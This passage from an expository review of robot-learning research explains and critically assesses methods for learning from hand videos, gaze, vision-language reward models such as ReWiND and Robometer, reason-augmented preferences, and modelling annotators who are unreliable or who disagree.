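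A second test compared hand demonstrations with teleoperation for putting a coffee capsule into a machine. Two users needed 3 and 2 minutes to record ten hand demonstrations, versus 10 and 14 minutes by teleoperation. With one hand demonstration from each user, HAND scored 5 and 4 out of 10, while STRAP scored 3 and 2.5 with one teleoperated demonstration from each. Both users had teleoperated robots before, and the acknowledgments thank two of the lab's PhD students, Yutai Zhou and Yigit Korkmaz, for taking part in the user studies. The time saving is large enough that it would probably hold for other people, but the study doesn't show that non-experts can teach a robot this way.

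HAND also needs play data that contains the necessary motions, filmed from a similar angle. Its two-dimensional paths leave out depth and don't show when the hand opens or closes, which would matter for tasks like folding laundry.

### Outperforming the demonstrator

Another drawback of teleoperated demonstrations is that the controls may be more limited than the robot. A joystick that moves an arm along one axis at a time produces slow, jerky demonstrations, and a robot trained by imitation learning copies them. In *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) keep the demonstrator's goal but let the robot find a faster way to reach it.

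Their method, LfCD-GRIP, trains a network to estimate how close each state is to the goal. A demonstrated state n steps before the end gets a proximity of δⁿ, where δ is slightly below 1. With δ = 0.95, the goal has a proximity of 1, a state 10 steps away has 0.60, and one 20 steps away has 0.36. The robot's reward for each step is the increase in proximity, whatever action it took.

An earlier version of this idea trained the network to give low proximity to states the robot visited by itself, which discouraged shortcuts. LfCD-GRIP instead finds states on the robot's path where the network's estimate is reliable. It runs the network several times with random parts switched off and counts the estimate as reliable if the results agree. It then fills in estimates for the states between two reliable ones. Suppose the robot leaves the demonstrated route 20 steps from the goal and takes four steps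 of its own to rejoin it 10 steps from the goal. The state halfway along this shortcut counts as 15 steps away and gets a proximity of 0.46. The robot earns the same reward in these four steps as it would have earned in ten steps on the demonstrated route.

In a simulated maze, the demonstrator could use only a tenth of the robot's maximum acceleration. LfCD-GRIP reached the goal every time, compared with 69% for the best of three standard imitation methods. It beat the earlier proximity method by a smaller margin, taking 100 steps instead of 113. On a real WidowX arm, a policy trained in simulation picked up and placed an object in 12 seconds, while the policy that copied the joystick demonstrations took 100. Li and colleagues call this ten times faster, but it is about eight times faster.

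The method requires a task with a clear end state, and reinforcement learning needs a simulator or a lot of practice. The method also treats slowness as a limitation of the demonstrator, but someone carrying a full cup of coffee moves slowly on purpose. A reward based only on reaching the goal could train the robot to hurry.

### Gaze as a guide to what matters

Even good demonstrations don't show which parts of an image explain the person's actions. If a self-driving car's camera can see a brake light on the dashboard, the policy may learn to brake when that light is on, because the light and braking always occur together in the training data. Researchers call this causal confusion. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani et al., 2025) addresses it by recording where people look while they demonstrate, on the assumption that drivers watch the traffic light and ignore the dashboard.

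GABRIL turns the recorded gaze into a mask, an image that is bright where the person looked and dark elsewhere. The mask includes fainter, wider spots for where they looked just before and just after. The policy's image network has its own map of which regions it responds to most, and training brings this map closer to the mask:

total loss = imitation loss + λ × difference between the network's map and the gaze mask

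The constant λ sets how much the gaze counts. The robot needs no eye tracker after training.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded 1,160 minutes of people playing Atari games and 71 minutes of driving in the CARLA simulator. To provoke causal confusion, they also tested versions of the games that displayed the player's previous action on the screen. GABRIL's improvement over plain imitation was 179% larger than the next-best method's in Atari and 76% larger in driving.

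Gaze takes no extra effort from the demonstrator, but recording it requires special equipment, and even experts get distracted. *AutoFocus-IL* (Gong, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a vision-language model to estimate what matters. The model uses 25 frames from a demonstration to summarize the task and list the objects that might appear. A separate detector finds these objects in every frame. Whenever the set of visible objects changes, the vision-language model picks the ones that matter for the demonstrator's current action. For instance, it should keep a pedestrian on the road but drop one on the sidewalk. AutoFocus-IL builds a mask around the chosen objects and penalizes the policy's image network for responding to anything outside it.

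AutoFocus-IL improved on plain imitation by 104% using the driving demonstrations that the GABRIL team had released, and by 50% on a real WidowX arm. It also outperformed methods that had access to recorded gaze, but the driving tests were small, with 20 drives per method on familiar routes and 20 on new ones.

These results weaken the case for eye trackers in tasks like driving, where most people would agree on what matters. Gaze could still be useful when what matters depends on the person, as when someone wants one of several cups, but neither study tested this.

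## 2025 to 2026: reward models for new tasks and for users who differ

*RoboCLIP* gave a practicing robot only one score per attempt, from a model that had learned mainly from videos of people. In 2025 and 2026, the lab and its collaborators trained reward models on videos of robots instead. The user would only have to describe a task in words, and the reward model would score the robot moment by moment as it practiced.

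### Running a video backwards

In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a network to estimate how much of a task a robot has completed, given an instruction and the video so far. For a successful demonstration, the training target is the fraction of the video that has passed, so a frame a quarter of the way through gets 0.25. If the video doesn't match the instruction, the target is 0 throughout.

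A network trained only on successes may learn that progress always rises, so the researchers made artificial failures by playing part of a video backwards. Suppose they stop a 100-frame video of a robot picking up a cup at frame 60 and rewind it by 20 frames. The robot now seems to grasp the cup and let go, and the progress value the network is trained to predict rises to 0.60 and falls back to 0.40. In simulation, the model's ranking of failed, nearly successful and successful attempts had a correlation of 0.82 with the true ranking. Without rewound videos, the correlation fell to 0.56.

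On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice with these rewards raised the average success rate over five tasks from 12% to 68%. The best competing reward model from the simulations achieved only 8% to 10%. Two of the five tasks were of a kind already in the training data, and the others added clutter, a new arrangement of objects or unfamiliar wording. The robot needed a few demonstrations of other tasks in the same setting, but none of the new tasks. A person also had to reset the scene after each attempt and tell the robot when it had succeeded.

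### Why failed runs are hard to label

Progress is easy to label in a successful demonstration because the last frame shows the finished task. Failed runs are harder to label. If a robot carries a marker almost to the pen holder and drops it, its progress rises and then falls, and someone has to decide by how much in each frame. Reward models that depend on progress labels therefore leave out most failed runs, although robots produce many of them.

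*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using comparisons. In a comparison, the model only has to learn that a successful run is better than the one with the dropped marker, so nobody has to decide whether that run deserves a score of 0.3 or 0.6.

Robometer builds on Qwen3-VL-4B, a pretrained vision-language model. During training, it receives an instruction and two videos, each reduced to eight frames so that the length of a video can't give away its quality. It adds up three losses with equal weight:

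total loss = progress loss + preference loss + success loss

The progress loss applies to the first video. For each frame, the model assigns probabilities to ten levels of progress between 0 and 1, and training shifts probability toward the correct level. The researchers omit this loss if the first video shows a failed run without a progress label.

The preference loss is the negative log of the probability that the model assigns to the better video. The success loss measures the model's error in predicting whether each frame of the first video shows the completed task, with extra weight on the rarer outcome.

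A robot usually gives Robometer one video and uses the predicted progress as its reward. The preference loss affects this prediction only indirectly, by training the network that the progress and preference predictions share to represent what separates a good run from a bad one.

### Comparisons without new labels

Liang and colleagues build the pairs of videos in three ways. Some pairs show the same task done with different degrees of success, such as a demonstration and a failed attempt. Others show two different tasks with an instruction that fits only one of them, so the model learns to give no reward for folding a towel when the user asked for coffee. The rest combine part of a successful video with a partly or fully rewound version of it, as in ReWiND.

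None of this requires people to compare videos, but it does rely on earlier labels of which runs succeeded. Many of the source datasets already included these labels, some of them generated automatically. For one dataset, the researchers used a vision-language model to filter out mislabeled or impossible tasks, which removed 45% of the runs. They also watched ten videos from each source to find out when the task was typically finished, because operators often keep recording afterwards.

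The resulting dataset, RBM-1M, contains 1,059,370 trajectories from 21 types of robot, along with some videos of people. The total counts some runs more than once because different cameras recorded them. About 140,000 trajectories come from datasets that mix successes and failures, and nearly three quarters of these are simulated, so real failures are still a small part of the data.

### What the comparisons add

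The researchers tested Robometer on videos from three universities that neither it nor the competing models had trained on. (The test set has 976 trajectories according to the main text and 571 according to the appendix.) They used Kendall's tau to measure how well each model ranked failed, partly successful and successful runs of the same task. Tau is 1 if the model orders every pair correctly and −1 if it reverses every pair.

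| Training of Robometer | Ranking agreement (tau) | Reward gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Progress and comparisons, no failed runs | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Progress and comparisons, with failed runs | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Comparisons helped a great deal even before the researchers added failed runs, because the model could still learn from rewound videos and mismatched tasks. All three versions tracked progress about equally well on successful videos, so a test that used only successes would have missed the improvement.

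RoboReward, a competing vision-language model that rates runs on a scale of 1 to 5, scored 0.50. Robometer scored 0.64 according to the results table and 0.66 according to the text. If there were no ties, 0.64 would mean that Robometer ordered 82% of pairs correctly, compared with 75% for RoboReward. When Liang and colleagues trained Robometer only on RoboReward's data, it scored 0.55, so the larger dataset explains more of the lead than the training method does. But Robometer can use the unlabeled failures in the larger dataset only because of its training method.

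On RoboReward's own benchmark, a larger version of RoboReward had an average error of 0.67 points, compared with 0.75 for the version of Robometer trained on the same data. The version of RoboReward that is the same size as Robometer had an average error of 0.85.

The researchers also reran the *RL-VLM-F* approach with a newer model, GPT-5 mini. This version picked the better of two runs 55.5% of the time, compared with 82.5% for Robometer. In this test, *RL-VLM-F* compared only the final images, while Robometer compared whole videos.

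### Practice with less supervision

In the main learning test, a robot arm had to take a bowl out of a crowded dish rack and put it on the table. The arm started with π0, a generalist policy that succeeded 20% of the time. The researchers left π0 unchanged and trained a second network to choose the random noise from which π0 generates its actions. Robometer supplied the rewards and detected when an attempt had succeeded, so people only had to reset the scene.

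After at most 45 minutes on the bowl task, the robot succeeded 85% of the time with Robometer (17 of 20 trials) and 55% with RoboReward (11 of 20). RoboReward often gave the highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt and reinforced the mistake. In a longer task, putting corn in a pot and then the lid on the pot, Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward left it at 20%. These results are encouraging, but each figure comes from 20 trials, which is too few to determine the size of the advantage.

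Robometer can also flag failures while a robot works, by checking whether predicted progress stalls or drops. On 100 runs of seven tasks, it had an average F1 score of 0.81, compared with 0.74 for RoboReward. F1 ranges from 0 to 1, and both missed failures and false alarms lower it. Robometer's scores ranged from 0.94 for moving a banana to 0.58 for folding a towel.

Liang and colleagues list several limitations. The model receives only a sample of frames, so it may miss an important event early in a very long task. It may not recognize rare kinds of failure. It can't detect contact forces or an unstable grip until the consequences are visible, and it doesn't predict whether a situation is dangerous. Long tasks also need detailed instructions. With only a brief description of making coffee, predicted progress tended to stall even as the robot advanced.

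### When a reward model learns a coincidence

A general reward model can score whether the robot put the bowl on the table, but a user may also have preferences that the instruction leaves out. Comparisons can reveal these, but a reward model trained on them may suffer from causal confusion, the problem that GABRIL addressed in policies. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that should pick up a box large enough for toys. In every comparison, the large box is red and the small one is blue. A reward model that gives red boxes a higher score fits every answer but fails when the large box is blue.

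Their method, ReCouPLe, asks for a short reason with each choice, such as "the box is larger". As with the comments of 2024, the reason becomes a vector ψ in the same space as the trajectory's embedding φ. ReCouPLe then splits φ into the part that points along ψ and everything else:

φ_reason = ((φ · ψ) / (ψ · ψ)) ψ

φ_rest = φ − φ_reason

The reward is the dot product of φ with a vector for the task, so it splits into the same two parts. In a toy space with one axis for size and one for color, let the task vector be (1, 1) and the reason be size, (1, 0). The user prefers A to B:

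| Trajectory | Reward from size | Reward from color | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with the large red box | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| B, with the small blue box | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Ordinary preference learning compares only the totals. A wins by 1.4, as it should, but more than half of that gap comes from color. If the colors were swapped, the large blue box would score 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 and the small red one 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1, so the robot would pick the wrong box.

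ReCouPLe applies the Bradley-Terry model only to the size gap of 0.6, which gives a 65% chance of preferring A and a loss of 0.44. It also adds an equality constraint, a penalty equal to the square of the gap in the rest of the reward. Here the penalty is 0.8² = 0.64 before weighting. Training reduces both losses by changing the embeddings so that the size gap grows and the color gap shrinks. If the color gap disappeared, the large box would get the higher reward in either color. A further penalty keeps the reason-aligned part from making up the whole reward.

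The equality constraint treats the stated reason as the only difference that matters. Someone who says "it's faster" may also have liked the smoother motion, and the penalty would suppress that preference. Hwang and colleagues therefore offer a looser version that only encourages the reason-aligned gap to be larger than the rest.

### Testing the reasons

The color-swap test used four simulated tasks in which a robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. In each task, the larger cube always had the same color during training, and the researchers swapped the colors afterwards. With camera images as input, ReCouPLe with the equality constraint predicted 98.5% of preferences correctly, averaged over the four tasks. A model trained on the same comparisons without reasons got 70.5%. When the input instead listed each cube's size, color and position, the gap was much smaller, at 88% versus 86%.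 The method seems to help most when a model can easily pick up the coincidence between color and size.

For the transfer test, the researchers trained on three tasks (pushing a puck, pushing it past a wall, and lifting it past a wall) and tested on lifting it with no wall. Accuracy was 66% with the equality constraint and 63% with the looser version, compared with 55% without reasons and 50% for random guessing. Training with reasons therefore helped on the new task, but the models still got more than a third of the preferences wrong.

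All of these preferences and reasons were synthetic rather than supplied by people. In the cube tasks, the reason was always that the cube is larger. In the puck tasks, a program drew the reason from the components of the true reward, favoring those that contributed most to the preference. The generated reasons were therefore relevant and usually important, whereas a person might give a vague reason or one they made up afterwards. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that they tested only in simulation.

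Users might not have to explain every choice, though. When only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons, accuracy on the color-swapped picking task was 78%, compared with 54% for a model trained on that task without reasons. Phrasing the reason in sixteen different ways didn't hurt accuracy.

### Unreliable people and people who disagree

When several people teach a robot, their answers may conflict because some of them make more mistakes or because they want different things. A small extension of the Bradley-Terry model separates the two:

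P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β × (R(A) − R(B)))

Here β measures how reliably a person's answers follow their own reward R. Suppose that for most people, the reward for A is 1 higher than the reward for B. Among them, a reliable person with β = 2 picks A 88% of the time, and an unreliable one with β = 0.2 picks it 55% of the time. Someone equally reliable who wants the opposite has a reward gap of −1 and picks A 12% of the time. The robot should give less weight to the unreliable person's answers, but it should learn a different reward for the person who disagrees.

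If half of the pooled answers favor A, everyone may be guessing, or two groups may firmly disagree. Several answers from the same person help tell these cases apart. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) points to methods that record who gave each answer. These methods can estimate people's accuracy and find groups with different views.

Daniels-Koch and Freedman point out in *The Expertise Problem* that an annotator's reliability depends on the subject as well as the person. Someone may be very good at judging whether a towel is neatly folded but bad at judging whether the robot's grip is secure. Freedman later joined Pavel Czempin, Bıyık and others on a workshop paper, *Improving Reward Learning by Estimating Annotator Expertise* (2025), which LiraLab lists among its publications. If a model that estimates expertise assumes that everyone shares one reward, it may rate a minority with different wishes as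 incompetent.

Bıyık's earlier work at Stanford models different wishes. In *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) assume that the data come from several "experts", each with their own weights on known features of a robot's trajectory. The experts rank sets of trajectories, and the method learns both the weights and the share of the data that comes from each expert:

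P(ranking) = sum over experts m of α_m × P(ranking | w_m)

Here α_m is expert m's share and w_m their weights. The Plackett-Luce model gives the probability of a ranking by applying the Bradley-Terry idea repeatedly, first to the choice of the best option, then to the choice of the best of those left, and so on. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), Bıyık's PhD thesis, explains that learning the mixture directly avoids the need for data already sorted into groups.

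Such a mixture could help a robot adapt to a new user. Suppose 60% of people want speed and 40% want caution, and a cautious person would pick A 88% of the time but a hurried one only 12%. If the new user picks A, the probability that they are cautious rises from 40% to 83%. The robot can't represent someone who fits neither group, and somebody usually has to choose the number of groups. *MoPLEx* (2026), which fits the same kind of mixture to rankings of language-model responses, also requires that choice.

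### Modeling each person

A more personal approach is to predict each individual's answers. *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (Jaggi, Murali and colleagues, 2024) did this for offensive language, without a robot. In the dataset, five people rated each sentence from 0 (least toxic) to 4 (most toxic), and each person rated 20 sentences.

Their best model's average error was 0.75 points when it used only the text. The error fell to 0.66 when the model also had the person's earlier ratings, and to 0.61 when survey answers and demographic details were added. Using these details creates a privacy risk, because a model can predict people's race and gender better than chance from the survey answers alone. The approach also doesn't distinguish careless ratings from sincere minority opinions, so it treats both as ratings to predict.

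*Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) handles both kinds of difference in one system, which personalizes the vibrations of an Xbox controller. The system fits a separate model to each user instead of pooling their preferences. Each model is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar vibrations feel about equally good and estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. The system uses information gain to choose pairs of vibrations, and users compare the two and rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5.

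The confidence rating sets the amount of noise, σ, that the model expects in the answer. Leaving out a small constant, the formula is:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((f(A) − f(B)) / σ)

Here f is how much the user likes a vibration, and Φ is the same function as in MILE. The researchers set σ to 9 for "very unsure", 1.7 for the middle rating and 0.01 for "very sure". If f is 1 higher for A than for the other vibration, the model gives a very unsure user a 54% chance of picking A and a user with middling confidence a 72% chance. A hesitant answer therefore changes the model very little. Using the same values for every user assumes that everyone means the same thing by "very sure", which the researchers list as a limitation.

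Thirteen people each answered 40 questions, which took about 13 minutes on average. The models then predicted 92.3% of their choices in further comparisons, but most of these comparisons were meant to be fairly easy, such as the predicted best vibration against the predicted worst. The study had no version without confidence ratings, so it doesn't show how much the ratings helped. Participants rated their satisfaction with the recommended vibrations 6.5 out of 7. But when they tuned their own favorite by hand, their model ranked it on average at only the 81st percentile, below about a fifth of all possible vibrations.
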